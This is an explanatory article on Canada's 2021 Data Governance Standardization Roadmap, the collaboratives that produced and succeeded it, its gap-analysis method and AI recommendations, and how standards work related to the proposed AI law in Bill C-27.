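# Canada's AI and Data Governance Standardization Collaborative and its roadmap

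## Who built the roadmap, and why (2019 to 2021)

The *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap* is a planning document about data governance, the rules and practices by which organizations collect, store, use, share and dispose of data. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the federal body that represents Canada in international standards work, published it in June 2021. The Data Governance Standardization Collaborative, a group SCC had convened two years earlier, wrote it. The roadmap covers 35 issues, from privacy and encryption to bias in AI systems, and makes one recommendation for each.

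The launch date, June 28, 2021, comes from the Government of Canada news release *Minister Champagne marks the launch of the Canadian Data Governance Standardization Collaborative* (2021). The AI and Data Governance (AIDG) Standardization Collaborative, which people usually date to 2023, succeeded the group that wrote the roadmap. "The AIDG Collaborative's roadmap" almost certainly refers to the 2021 document.

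### Standards, and who checks them

A standard is a document that sets out agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity or its results. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

A home furnace shows how the parts of the system fit together. *SCC's Innovation Initiative*, a 2021 report by the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) on its work with companies, describes the case of iGEN Technologies, which had built a furnace that generates its own electricity. The firm needed approval from regulators and a safety certificate before it could sell the furnace, but there was no standard to certify it against. SCC helped iGEN lead the writing of a Canadian standard, which built on a European one.

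With a standard in place, a laboratory can test the furnace and a certifier can confirm that it passes, a process called conformity assessment. Buyers and regulators also need some assurance that the laboratory and the certifier are competent, so SCC accredits them, which means it formally recognizes their competence. In principle, the same system works for data. An auditor could check a hospital against a standard on patient consent, and SCC could accredit the auditor.

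Standards development organizations (SDOs) write the standards. The roadmap's overview of the field lists four that SCC has accredited: CSA Group, ULC Standards, the Canadian General Standards Board and the CIO Strategy Council. An accredited SDO can submit its standards to SCC for approval as National Standards of Canada. The CIO Strategy Council is closest to the roadmap's subject because it had already published standards on data governance, digital identity and AI.

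SCC is Canada's member at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. According to SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal for SC 42 in November 2017, and the committee first met in April 2018. Countries take part through their national bodies, so a Canadian expert in SC 42 works on behalf of SCC.

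Canada's part in SC 42 overlaps with the roadmap in timing and people. In October 2020, while the Collaborative was drafting the roadmap, SC 42 approved the project for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organization manages its AI, and assigned it to Working Group 1. By November 2024, a Canadian, Paul Cotton, was leading that working group. The Collaborative's membership list also includes a Paul Cotton, founder of a British Columbia firm. James MacFie of Microsoft Canada sat on the Collaborative's steering committee and chaired Canada's mirror committee for SC 42, the group that works out the Canadian position.

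### The Digital Charter and "soft law"

The Collaborative resulted from a federal policy paper, Canada's Digital Charter, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department, launched in May 2019. The Charter set out ten draft principles for the government's work on data and digital technology. It described standards as a tool for supporting innovation and keeping Canadian companies competitive. It also raised the possibility that Canada could "help shape global norms" instead of taking them from others.

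SCC convened the Collaborative that summer in response. The group was to find the areas of data governance where standards would help, identify which of those standards already existed, and propose who should write the missing ones and when. SCC paid for the work and took the method from the American National Standards Institute, which had run similar collaboratives for about 15 years.

By the time the group finished, there was more reason to hurry. Britain had published a National Data Strategy. The European Commission had proposed a Data Governance Act in 2020 and, in April 2021, an AI regulation that would rely heavily on standards and conformity assessment. So many organizations were now writing data standards that the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) thought the volume was adding to the confusion. This concern explains why SCC set up a planning body to coordinate the work rather than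 another drafting committee.

The roadmap also makes an argument specific to Canada. Provinces and territories hold much of the power over health, schooling and privacy, and their rules differ. The roadmap argues that in this "patchwork of regulations", a standard can act as "soft law" that is easier to understand and comply with than a statute, and is the same across jurisdictions. Each province could cite the same standard in its own regulations without having to pass identical laws, and a company working in six provinces could build its systems to one document.

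This works only up to a point, because a shared standard can't legalize a data transfer that one province allows and another forbids. The roadmap's analysis of accountability rules says that differing provincial laws may get in the way "unless there is harmonization." Enforcement is another problem. A background paper on e-learning in the roadmap's annexes found clear policies at the provincial, school-board and national levels but little enforcement in schools. Soft law seems most useful where provincial laws don't address an issue, or where they have similar requirements in different words.

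### The members

SCC opened the Collaborative to any Canadian stakeholder, with or without experience of standards work, and more than 220 people joined. Anil Arora, the Chief Statistician of Canada and head of Statistics Canada, was the public-sector co-chair. Philip Dawson, senior policy counsel at the Responsible AI Institute, was the private-sector co-chair.

A count of the published membership list gives roughly this balance:

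| Category in the list | People (approx.) | Some of their organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 114 | RBC, TD Bank Group, Loblaw, TELUS, BlackBerry, Equifax Canada |
| Government | 67 | Statistics Canada, ISED, Health Canada, Service New Brunswick, City of Winnipeg |
| Civil society | 20 | Open North, AI Global, Canada Health Infoway |
| Academia | 16 | McGill University, University of Ottawa, University of Guelph, Vector Institute |
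| Standardization | 9 | CSA Group, ULC Standards, IEEE Canada, CIO Strategy Council |
| Indigenous governments and organizations | 1 | First Nations Information Governance Centre |

Half the members came from industry, where finance was prominent. RBC, a bank, and TransUnion, a credit bureau, each had four members. Two of the 16 academic members were students. The membership categories are also imprecise. Green Shield Canada, a health-benefits company, appears under both industry and civil society, and the steering committee's civil society members include a partner at a data law firm and a lawyer at Dentons. So probably fewer than 20 members were there to speak for consumers or the public.

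The 34-member steering committee was more evenly balanced, with 11 people from government, eight from industry, seven from civil society, four from academia, three from standardization and one from an Indigenous organization. But 10 of the 11 government members were federal officials, and the other came from Prince Edward Island. That is little provincial representation for a roadmap that presents standards as a bridge between provinces, although officials from British Columbia, Saskatchewan, Ontario, Quebec and New Brunswick joined the wider group.

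Four working groups did the drafting, each responsible for one stretch of the life of data:

- **Foundations of Data Governance**, under Carole Piovesan (INQ Data Law) and Joni Brennan (Digital ID and Authentication Council of Canada)
- **Data Collection, Organization and Grading**, under Michel Girard (Centre for International Governance Innovation) and Eric Rancourt (Statistics Canada)
- **Data Access, Sharing and Retention**, under Charles Taillefer (ISED) and Evgueni Loukipoudis (Canada's Digital Technology Supercluster)
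- **Data Analytics, Solutions and Commercialization**, under Grace Abuhamad (ServiceNow) and Maithili Mavinkurve (Sightline Innovation)

The last group handled most of the AI issues, including explainability and bias. It was the only one whose co-chairs both came from industry.

The groups began work in January 2020 and soon had to do everything online. They had hoped to finish by the end of that year. The Standards Council of Canada describes the result as a consensus of those who actively took part, which does not necessarily reflect the views of each member or employer.

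### Three use cases and a consultation

In the summer of 2020, the Collaborative set up small expert groups to work through the issues in three sectors. Each group met five or six times. Their task was to clarify gaps, not to write standards.

The most immediate example came from community health data. Early in the pandemic, health regions had no common codes for protective equipment, so Canada could deliver equipment to health workers but could not specify exactly which type they needed. The health group also told the Collaborative that its list of issues had gaps, including how to manage Indigenous data and remove identifying details from records. It suggested merging many of the issues, but the published roadmap still has 35.

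The second case, led by Senator Colin Deacon and Joni Brennan, combined digital identity with open banking, in which customers let other companies use their bank data. Millions of Canadians were already sharing this data, but without a formal system they relied on "screen-scraping", in which a third party typically logs in with the customer's own credentials and copies the data. An analyst from the Canadian Food Inspection Agency led the third case, on digital supply chains for fresh produce. The food industry was wary of anything that sounded like regulation, and the group warned that over-ambitious standards could paralyse the firms they were meant to help.

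SCC then took the three subjects to a national consultation in December 2020 and January 2021. More than 160 people attended nine sessions, six in English and three in French. SCC describes the consultation as a way of checking in with Canadians and of "building a brand" for data governance standards. Most of the participants SCC describes came from organizations with a stake in the matter, such as banks, medical associations, technology firms and regulators. The three sessions on digital identity and open banking drew more than 100 people, while the three on health drew a little over 20.

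Participants broadly agreed that Canada was falling behind other countries, that consent forms were too hard to understand, and that people should have more control over their own data. But one concern in the banking sessions was that companies might use standards to entrench their market power, a fair worry about a process in which half the members came from industry. In the health sessions, someone asked whether privacy should sometimes give way to the public good.

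The working groups had settled on their 35 issues almost a year before these sessions, so the consultation was unlikely to change the list. SCC left the recommendations from the sessions for the action plans it planned for after publication.

### The Indigenous engagement

SCC hired a research firm, Firelight, to bring in the views of First Nations, Inuit and Métis people. Firelight recounts a case in which a University of British Columbia professor collected more than 800 blood samples from the Nuu-chah-nulth Nation for a study of arthritis, then used them in over 200 unrelated research reports without going back to the Nation. Abuses like this led to the idea of Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of an Indigenous governing body to control data about its people, lands and resources. In 1998, First Nations had set out their own principles of ownership, control, access and possession,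 known as OCAP.

Firelight ran an online survey for three weeks in January and February 2021. Thirty-six people completed it, all in English. Of the 30 who said whose data they worked with, 29 named First Nations data, six Inuit data and six Métis data, with some overlap. Firelight also invited 16 experts to interviews. Eight agreed, and some brought colleagues, so 12 people took part. Ten worked for First Nations organizations, one for an Inuit organization and one for a body that handles data from all three peoples. Nobody from a national or regional Métis organization took part.

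Firelight acknowledges these limits and says that its findings do not represent a pan-Indigenous view. The survey was meant to cover all 35 issues, but time and money ran short, so it covered only the ten from the Foundations group. Respondents were not asked to rate the issues on AI bias or explainability.

In interviews, several participants said that the main problem was the failure to recognize Indigenous governments as sovereign decision-makers over their own data, and that shortages of money, training and access followed from it. One found it ironic that First Nations were not driving the Collaborative's work. Gwen Phillips of the Ktunaxa Nation said that standards had to be tied to actual relationships between nations and could not be "a pan-exercise." These views are hard to reconcile with the soft-law argument, which treats differences between jurisdictions as an obstacle for a common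 standard to overcome, because these participants' aim was to have their own jurisdiction.

Firelight wrote that the working groups included no Indigenous representatives. The membership list includes Jonathan Dewar, head of the First Nations Information Governance Centre, on the steering committee and a member from the Alexis Nakota Sioux Nation under standardization. These entries do not contradict Firelight, because the list does not show which working group, if any, most members joined.

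Firelight recommended further work with Inuit and Métis organizations and more Indigenous involvement in the Collaborative, possibly including seats in the working groups. It also recommended a role in later phases for bodies that already write their own standards or principles. The Standards Council of Canada accepted that its plan to carry out the roadmap should include these steps and that Indigenous organizations would need resources to take part.

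## What the 2021 roadmap found and recommended

The Collaborative searched published standards worldwide for any that addressed its 35 issues, and based 35 recommendations on what it found and what was missing. Each recommendation is a sentence or short paragraph on what should be standardized, with a priority and a suggestion of who might do the work.

The search found a great deal on cybersecurity and encryption but very little on AI. The working group found no published standard that it considered a direct match for bias or for explaining AI decisions.

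### From 821 notes to 35 issues

The four working groups began by brainstorming the needs and challenges in their areas. The Standards Council of Canada counted 821 notes from these sessions, which became 53 issues. Members then voted on how important each issue was and which group should take it. They merged 10 overlapping issues, added six, and set aside 14 that seemed less pressing or too vague. They confirmed the resulting 35 issues in January 2020.

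Each group described its issues and proposed search terms, more than 500 in all. SCC's researchers ran the terms through IHS, a commercial database covering more than 200 standards organizations. They kept only current editions in English or French. Where several countries had adopted the same international standard, they kept the original. The searches returned about 25,000 results, and removing duplicates cut this to about 12,000. That total still counts some standards more than once, because a standard that came up under several issues stayed on each list.

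Members then sorted the results into four tiers:

- **Tier I:** matches both the keyword and the description of the issue, and looks as if it would address the problem
- **Tier II:** matches in part, and might solve some of the problem or help someone write a new standard
- **Tier III:** useful only in a narrow setting, such as one industry
- **Tier IV:** not relevant

Each standard was judged by its citation and title, not its text. This is understandable with 12,000 entries, but it produced some odd results. The Tier I list for the technical elements of AI has more than 120 entries, including the 1987 Oil Spill Conference and a guide to estimating the properties of aquifers. The Tier I list for digital literacy opens with a document on how fisheries can adapt to climate change.

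The groups sent the sorted lists to standards development organizations for checking and asked what else was in draft. They then looked for gaps, which they defined as issues that no published standard, specification or similar document covers. For each issue, they recorded whether research had to come first, what to do, how soon, and who might do it.

SCC had borrowed its method from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which used the same format for its 2023 roadmap on electric vehicles. That roadmap lists 37 gaps, ranks each one high, medium or low, and marks 23 as needing research first.

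To set priorities, the Canadian groups were to score each gap from 1 to 3 on four criteria:

| Criterion | What earns a 3 | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | The need is urgent | The need is not critical |
| Achievability | The project is near completion | The project is new |
| Scope | It needs few resources | It needs a lot of money, time or research |
| Effect | The return is high | The return is low |

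Issues with a total score of 10 to 12 were high priority, for action within two years. Those scoring 7 to 9 were medium priority (two to five years), and those scoring 4 to 6 were low priority (five years or more).

Half of the score therefore rewards work that needs few resources or is nearly finished. A new project that needs a lot of research gets 1 for achievability and 1 for scope, so it can score at most 8, a medium priority, even with top marks for criticality and effect. This put AI at a disadvantage because its standards were new and the working group thought all its issues needed research.

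The roadmap gives a rank for each issue but not the scores behind it. Annex A, which holds the detailed gap analysis, ranks 10 issues high, 12 medium and three low. The other 10 have combined ranks, such as "Medium/Low", although the scoring system has no such category.

### Foundations, collection and access

The foundations group (issues 1 to 10) covered matters such as accountability, privacy and professional roles. It found a very large number of cybersecurity standards, many written for a single sector such as transportation. The group thought that having so many was an obstacle to common rules, and recommended more work on standards that apply across sectors. It found few standards for digital literacy, mainly for young people and schools, so it asked for ones that would suit older people, vulnerable groups and people whose first language is neither English nor French. It ranked both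 issues high.

Secondary use of data, meaning use for a purpose other than the original one, was rated medium. For example, a hospital might use patients' treatment records for research. Most of the relevant standards dealt with access to data, and few with consent. The group recommended best practices for "dynamic" consent, which people can adjust over time, and for using data without identifying details.

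In the collection group (issues 11 to 18), data linkage brought in the most results, but nearly all of them belonged to other issues. Linkage means combining records from two or more sources, and it can identify a person whom no single source identifies. The group saw an important gap outside health and ranked linkage between medium and low.

Manual tagging, in which people label data by hand to correct the errors of automated systems, had the fewest results, with only 27 in the top two tiers. The group ranked it high. It also ranked discoverability (knowing what data exists and how to find it) high, even though 45% of its results fell in the top two tiers. The group had not yet determined whether those standards left a significant gap, so a high rank was not a reliable sign that standards were missing.

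The access and sharing group (issues 19 to 29) often found standards for the technology but not for the dealings between people and organizations. It wanted standard language for data-sharing contracts and pointed to a Singaporean framework that sets out three models for sharing. Most of the standards relevant to trusted data intermediaries, such as data trusts that make decisions about data on other people's behalf, covered how to secure the data. They did not cover what would qualify an organization to call itself trusted, and the term had no clear meaning in Canada. The group recommended, as a medium priority, standards that any such intermediary would have to meet.

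The same group worried about data collected from people without any action on their part. For example, a drone's owner can photograph the cars and swimming pools in a neighbourhood and sell the pictures. Standards existed for connected devices in general, but the group saw a need for an authority to oversee this kind of collection. It recommended standard policies on who may authorize data collection, how to enforce the authorization and when the collector may share the results. It gave this recommendation a priority between high and medium.

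### The AI issues

The analytics group (issues 30 to 35) had the shortest list, and four of its six issues were directly about AI.

| Issue | What the group wanted to standardize | Priority | Suggested bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30. Technical elements of AI | Terminology, the stages of an AI system's life, and specifications for verification and validation | High/Medium | AI industry associations, regulators, an international SDO |
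| 31. Data value chain | How to put a value on data | Medium/Low | A national, regional or international SDO |
| 32. Transparency of data analytics | How to tell people what happens to their data, and the risks | High | AI industry associations, regulators, an international SDO |
| 33. Explainability | How to explain an AI system's capabilities and results in human terms | Medium | A national, regional or international SDO |
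| 34. Bias | Ways to identify bias and, where necessary, manage it | Medium | A national, regional or international SDO |
| 35. Performance management systems | How organizations that build or use AI govern it | Medium | AI industry associations, regulators, an international SDO |

The work on technical elements started with vocabulary. There were many published definitions of AI terms but no consensus on them, which made it harder for regulators, companies and consumers to communicate. The group also wanted technical methods for verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what people need).

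The group's search returned many standards, but most were irrelevant, and the sector-specific ones mainly covered health and transportation. The group also noted a lack of standards that the public service could use. It took the small number of direct matches as a sign that AI standards were only beginning, with SC 42, the international AI committee, already working on the AI life cycle. This is a reasonable account of the field in 2021, but it is hard to reconcile with the 120-odd entries in Tier I for the same issue. Either the final list kept many entries that should have been removed, or the group counted direct matches in some other way.

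The search on explainability returned many documents but none in Tier I, mostly because the documents used the keywords in a different sense. Some Tier II standards on information technology risk were partly helpful. The group saw a conflict between the demand for transparency and the ability of AI systems to adapt as they work. The problem gets worse when several layers of algorithms feed into one recommendation, and worse again in regulated sectors, where a company must also show the regulator that it still follows existing rules.

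The recommendation does not cover any of this in much detail. A patient and an auditor need different explanations of the same decision, and "human terms" could describe either. The medium rank is also a little surprising, because someone who read only the executive summary would expect explainability to rank near the top. The summary made ethical, explainable AI one of the roadmap's three themes, alongside quality and trust, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published Data Governance Standardization Roadmap*, an entry in a policy tracker, presents the three themes as the recommendations themselves.

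The group gave a clear high rank only to transparency towards people whose data an organization analyses. Its examples included a "nutrition label" for data and the icons that Toronto's Sidewalk Labs project, by then closed, had developed to show what type of data it collected.

### Bias, from search to recommendation

In Issue 34, for example, the group defined bias as a systematic difference in how a person or system treats some people, groups or objects compared with others. Bias in this sense is not always wrong, and the group noted that some technologies have some bias by design.

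Its examples included American systems for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, where years of biased policing had skewed the results. Another example was insurance, where young drivers often pay more. The group left open whether the higher premium is bias if the data show that young drivers have more accidents.

The search on the group's keywords returned few results, none in Tier I. Most of the documents used those words in a different sense. One reached Tier II because its treatment of trustworthiness covered bias. This was probably the 2020 ISO/IEC technical report on trustworthiness in AI, which appears under several other issues.

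Members then added more documents. An ISO/IEC report on bias in AI systems and an IEEE standard on algorithmic bias were both in preparation, so a search of published standards would have missed them. But members also listed a 2019 Canadian standard on the ethical design and use of automated decision systems, written by the CIO Strategy Council. The gap analysis does not discuss how much of the issue that standard already covered, a strange omission given that the document was meant to identify gaps in the standards Canadians already had.

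The group concluded that both general and sector-specific standards on bias were needed. It recommended standardizing the "protocols, processes and assessments" for identifying bias and, where necessary, managing it. It said research was needed and ranked the issue medium.

The scoring system probably explains why bias ranked as a medium priority. Suppose members gave it 3 for criticality and 3 for effect. International work was underway, which was worth 2 for achievability. The need for research counted against it on scope, and a 1 there would have left it with 9 points, one short of high priority. So the group may well have thought that bias was critical and still ranked it medium. Even so, a government that followed the rankings would have turned to the manual tagging of data before discrimination by AI systems.

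A standard can specify which groups an insurer should compare, what to measure and how to record the results, but it can't settle whether the young driver's premium is fair, because that depends on what differences in treatment a society is willing to accept.

### Management systems

The last AI issue concerns management system standards, which set out the policies and processes an organization must have, from assessing risk to handling unexpected events. An auditor can check those processes without testing each AI model, although good processes don't guarantee that any particular model works well.

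Most of what the search found here was irrelevant, and the rest was general management and governance standards or standards for traditional industries. ISO/IEC was in the preparatory stages of ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for AI management systems, and the group wrote it into the recommendation. This is the only one of the 35 recommendations that names a specific standard, so it is easier to follow up. But the group asked for "diverse participation" in writing such standards, and ISO/IEC could publish one on time without it.

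### Why completion is hard to judge

Some of the recommendations don't follow from the findings. On accountability frameworks (issue 1), the foundations group reported "no definitive gap", and more than half of the relevant standards dated from 2017 or later, but the group still recommended developing national best practices. It also found no large gap on interoperability, and the access group found none on data retention, subject to further research, but the roadmap makes recommendations on both. By the Collaborative's definition of a gap, there was little or nothing to close on these three issues, so it is unclear what would count as closing it.

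For data privacy (issue 6), the search found many relevant standards but few on data rights, stewardship or new technologies such as AI. The group called for harmonized privacy and security legislation across Canada rather than new standards to fill these gaps. Only Parliament and the provincial and territorial legislatures can pass such legislation, so neither an SDO nor the privacy commissioners, whom the group suggested for the job, could carry out the recommendation.

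The wording also differs within the document. In Annex A the recommendation is only to harmonize legislation, while the main text adds "using standardization solutions where appropriate". The main text also mentions standards or standardization in four other foundations recommendations where Annex A does not. Perhaps an editor wanted to bring policy proposals back within the scope of a standards roadmap. Someone checking progress would first have to choose which version to use.

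The roadmap also does not make clear who was responsible for carrying out its recommendations. Annex A suggests organizations but states that the list is neither conclusive nor in order of preference, so being listed committed nobody to anything. For digital literacy, the suggestions include education ministries and media outlets, which do not normally write standards. For the management of ontologies, the shared vocabularies that make data from different databases compatible, one suggestion is LOINC, which is a set of codes for laboratory and clinical observations rather than an organization. None of the six entries from the analytics group names a specific organization.

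The deadlines are not firm either, because the Standards Council of Canada describes the time ranges as targets for "taking action", which could mean starting the work or finishing it. The executive summary presents all of the recommendations as work for the next five years, but three issues, including encryption, are ranked low, which gives them a range of five years or more. The closing chapter calls for work on "dozens of issues" right away, but only 10 are clearly ranked high.

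The roadmap also shows signs of haste. Its encryption entry refers readers to a separate issue on de-identification, number 46, but the published list stops at 35 and has no issue on de-identification. The reference is probably left over from the earlier list of 53 issues.

Even a published standard might not be enough to fulfil a recommendation. The foundations group observed that interoperability standards already existed but too few organizations used them. Counting new documents will overstate progress if a recommendation aims to change what organizations do. One technical report on bias might be enough to resolve issue 34 if the aim is only to have a document, even if no company ever applied it.

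The American electric vehicle roadmap shows that the underlying method can support closer tracking. It gives each of its 37 gaps a single rank, and ANSI (2025) reported on new work by SDOs, changes to existing gaps and additional gaps to consider. ANSI (2026) later raised three issues from medium to high priority, including fire protection for vehicles parked or charging in or near older buildings. To do the same for AI bias, SCC would first have had to decide which documents it wanted, who would write them and what they had to contain, but it left those decisions to later action plans.

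## The AI and Data Governance Collaborative and the proposed AI law (2022 to 2025)

In its April 2021 budget, before the roadmap came out, the federal government gave SCC $8.6 million over five years to advance AI standards and conformity assessment. The money came through the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which had begun in 2017 by building up research centres and talent and now had a separate pillar for standards. AI Governance Tracker's *Standards Council of Canada's AI Program (AI and Data Governance Standardization)*, a secondary source, dates the funding from the 2021–22 to the 2025–26 fiscal year.

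SCC had a budget for AI about two years before it launched a group to advise on priorities. In the meantime, it used some of the money to test a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 at ATB Financial, an Alberta bank.

### The new group

The AIDG Collaborative's steering committee first met on July 24, 2023, and the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) treats that meeting as the formal launch. SCC's 2023–24 annual report, *Reaching Forward to a Better Future* (2024), says that the group would build on the roadmap's recommendations. The group's members came from government, industry, civil society, Indigenous organizations, academia and standards development organizations. The report does not name or count them or describe any working groups, so it does not show whether industry again supplied half the members.

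Anil Arora, the Chief Statistician, chaired the new group alongside Philip Dawson, his co-chair from 2019, and Ashley Casovan, who represented civil society. Dawson and Casovan had both worked at the Responsible AI Institute, which was also SCC's partner in the ATB trial and assessed the bank's AI applications against its own certification scheme. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but two of the people leading the work on AI certification therefore had ties to an organization with its own scheme.

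In a launch statement that the testing company Intertek reposted as *New Collaborative to advance responsible AI and data governance*, SCC's chief executive, Chantal Guay, said the group would support Canadian innovation and make sure that people develop and use AI safely. The aims in the annual report lean towards innovation. They include supporting the Canadian economy, giving Canadian innovators a larger role and keeping domestic standards consistent with international ones, but not protecting consumers. They also include support for Indigenous leadership in the digital economy, which Firelight's participants had found missing from the earlier work.

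According to Digital Watch's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023), an automated summary of a session at the UN's 2023 Internet Governance Forum, Casovan said the group would pick specific uses of AI and develop standards to suit each one, from the data through to the finished product.

SCC had also planned to publish a roadmap for AI. Standards Council of Canada's *Amplifying Our Impact* (2024), the annual report for 2022–23, lists "AI standardization roadmap published" as a target for that year. It marks the target as deferred because the AI and data governance programs each had five years to run. The next year's targets omitted the AI roadmap but included seven standardization strategies responding to "Standardization Roadmap Round 1", presumably the 2021 document. The label suggests that SCC expected a second round, but no roadmap from the AIDG Collaborative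 appears to have followed.

### The white paper

The most substantial document connected with the group is the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), a white paper that the University of Toronto institute prepared for SCC that January, six months before the steering committee met. INQ Law, the firm of a co-chair of the 2021 foundations group, contributed to it. The institute based the paper on interviews and published sources. As advice written for a standards body, it predictably recommends more standards work, but it also discusses the weaknesses of standards quite openly.

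Its main worry was that international AI rules would diverge. The European Union was preparing a detailed law backed by European standards. China was promoting its own standards abroad through investment in digital infrastructure. The United States preferred voluntary frameworks from its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three had large enough markets to spread their rules abroad, while Canada would have to adapt. The institute gives the example of a Canadian start-up whose software helps banks decide on business loans. If European and international standards conflicted, the firm might have to build and test two versions, which many small companies could not afford.

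However, the institute thought European standards were unlikely to differ much from international ones, because developing new standards is expensive and a 1991 agreement between ISO and its European counterpart gives priority to international work. Fragmentation was therefore more of a risk than something that had already happened.

More immediately, the existing standards were hard to use. SC 42 had published 16 documents and had 25 more underway, but most of the published ones were technical reports that gave background rather than instructions. *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, counts 420 relevant standards in a Canadian database and more than 500 in a British one. A bank might still not learn from them how to check its lending model. The institute wanted the Collaborative to turn general standards into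 guidance for particular industries, as the ATB trial was doing for finance.

The white paper makes seven general recommendations:

- Start with the areas on which governments already agreed: risk management, bias, quality management, governance and impact assessment.
- Get more Canadians into SC 42's work, especially consumers and academics.
- Help small companies take part, for example through a liaison who could speak for them at meetings.
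- Engage with Indigenous peoples and address data sovereignty.
- Encourage industry and researchers to bring their findings to standards committees, perhaps with tax credits for research tied to a proposal.
- Make standards work more open and diverse.
- Borrow ideas from abroad, such as Britain's online hub for AI standards and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework.

The institute's advice about industry is somewhat in conflict with its advice about openness. It warns that large multinationals already have the most time and money to shape standards, but it also looks for ways for companies to contribute without sitting on committees. This could help a start-up with no staff to spare, but it could also give a large firm another way to influence standards, which a membership list would not show.

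The advice on participation conflicted with SCC's budget. Canadian experts volunteer for international committees, and SCC pays some of their costs. In 2023, the year of the white paper, it cut that support by half. According to SCC's *Enabling the Economy of the Future* (2024), a summary of its corporate plan, Canada fell from tenth among G20 countries for participation in 2008 to the bottom three by 2024. These figures cover all subjects, and Canada was still active on AI, where its experts had secured changes to add generative AI to the international definitions. But the new money for AI standards came from temporary programs, while the base budget that supports international work had not grown in more than a decade.

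### Partners and priority uses

The institute also proposed joint projects with Canada's two main trading partners. It suggested working with Europe to combine two kinds of certification. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organization's processes, whereas the EU's draft law would require evidence about the AI product itself. A Canadian company might need both, so the institute wanted a single assessment to count for both. ISO and IEC had no mechanism for this, although food safety schemes already used both kinds of certification.

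The proposals for the United States were more modest. SCC could test how Canadian businesses in different sectors applied NIST's draft framework for managing AI risk, then help compare it with ISO/IEC 42001. Companies could use the comparison to avoid repeating checks. In November 2023, SCC met NIST's senior leadership to discuss working more closely on standards and conformity assessment, including for AI.

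The institute proposed three criteria for choosing which uses of AI to develop standards for. Existing laws or policies should address the use, it should raise issues of trustworthy AI that matter for research or business, and Canada should already have a recognized strength in it. The white paper applies these criteria to three examples.

| Use of AI | Law or policy | Trustworthy AI | Canadian strength |
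|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory technology, such as audit tools | British regulators were testing it | Fairness, explainability and oversight | Research on markets for AI regulation |
| Credit scoring | High risk in the EU's draft law | Fairness and explainability | A fast-growing financial technology sector |
| Climate change | International climate treaties | Safety, robustness and accountability | Federal funding and industry clusters |

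This was an improvement on 2020, when the earlier Collaborative chose health data, digital banking and food supply without a published method. But the criteria are loose, and climate change meets the first one only because climate treaties exist, though they contain little about AI. None of the criteria covers how badly people could be hurt. AI in policing could do serious harm and still not meet the criteria if Canada had no industry to promote.

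### What the proposed law required

In June 2022, while SCC was preparing the new group, the government introduced AIDA as part of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act. The rest of the bill dealt mainly with privacy. AIDA was Canada's first comprehensive attempt to regulate AI, and it would have applied to private companies but not to federal institutions.

The proposed law would have required a company responsible for an AI system to assess whether the system was "high-impact". If it was, the company would have had to identify the risks of harm and biased output, reduce them, and monitor whether its measures worked. It would also have had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Breaking these rules could have cost a company up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue,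 whichever was greater.

The bill defined an output as biased if it disadvantaged someone, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex or age. The 2021 roadmap had left open whether it is biased to charge young drivers more for insurance. Under the bill's definition, the answer would have depended on whether the insurer could justify the difference. Parliament and the courts would have set the test for justification, rather than a standards committee.

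The bill left the government to set the criteria for "high-impact" systems, and the details of most duties, by regulation. In March 2023 the industry department, ISED, published a companion document with examples of such systems, including ones that screen job applicants or identify people from biometric data. ISED expected to need at least two years after the bill passed to consult on the regulations and write them. The consultation would cover, among other subjects, which standards and certifications companies should use. Later in 2023 the minister proposed writing seven classes of high-impact system into the bill.

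The bill's preamble said that AI crossing provincial and international borders "should be consistent with national and international standards". But the Schwartz Reisman Institute noted that it was still unclear whether and how the new rules would rely on standards. The EU's draft law was much clearer, because a company could show that it met the legal requirements by following an official European standard. AIDA did not give companies this option, although regulations might have added it.

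### How the bill and the standards work were connected

The clearest link between the Collaborative and the proposed law is in SCC's corporate plan, where SCC said it was "strongly committed to supporting Bill C-27". SCC also wrote that the federal government had given it $17 million for standards work in support of the Digital Charter Implementation Act, and that it would use the money to run a five-year program on AI and data governance.

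That figure probably overstates the link. The 2021 budget had given SCC $17 million, with $8.6 million for AI standards and $8.4 million for data governance standards. If this is the same money, the government had committed it more than a year before it introduced the bill. The plan assigns the AI program to the national AI strategy in one place and to the bill in another. The bill seems to have given existing programs a new purpose rather than created them.

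The white paper raises the question of whether SC 42's documents should reflect parts of Bill C-27, and whether the bill's terms matched the international vocabulary. For example, the international definition of AI refers to "human-defined objectives", but the bill's did not. A mismatch like this could leave a company unsure whether a system covered by the standard was also covered by the law.

Other connections are only inferences. The roadmap came out a year before the bill, so it could not have been a response to the bill. It may have influenced the people who drafted the bill, since ISED had officials in the first Collaborative, but there is no direct evidence of this. The bill did not give SCC or the AIDG Collaborative a formal role. They could reasonably have expected the regulations to cite standards they had promoted, but ISED had not yet decided whether the regulations would do so.

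### Whether standards can do the work of law

Relying on standards in this way would have given private committees some influence over how the law worked in practice. Critics object that some groups lack the time and money to take part in these committees. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that some standards organizations give more votes to members that pay higher fees, and warns of regulatory capture, in which companies control the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Participants at the 2023 forum where Casovan spoke similarly complained that consumer groups often lack the technical knowledge and resources to take part.

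Wider membership would not fully answer the criticism. Human rights organizations had warned that if Europe's AI standards did not address rights adequately, companies could follow them and still defeat the purpose of the law. A committee that agrees on how to measure a facial recognition system's error rate still has no authority to decide whether the police should be allowed to use the system.

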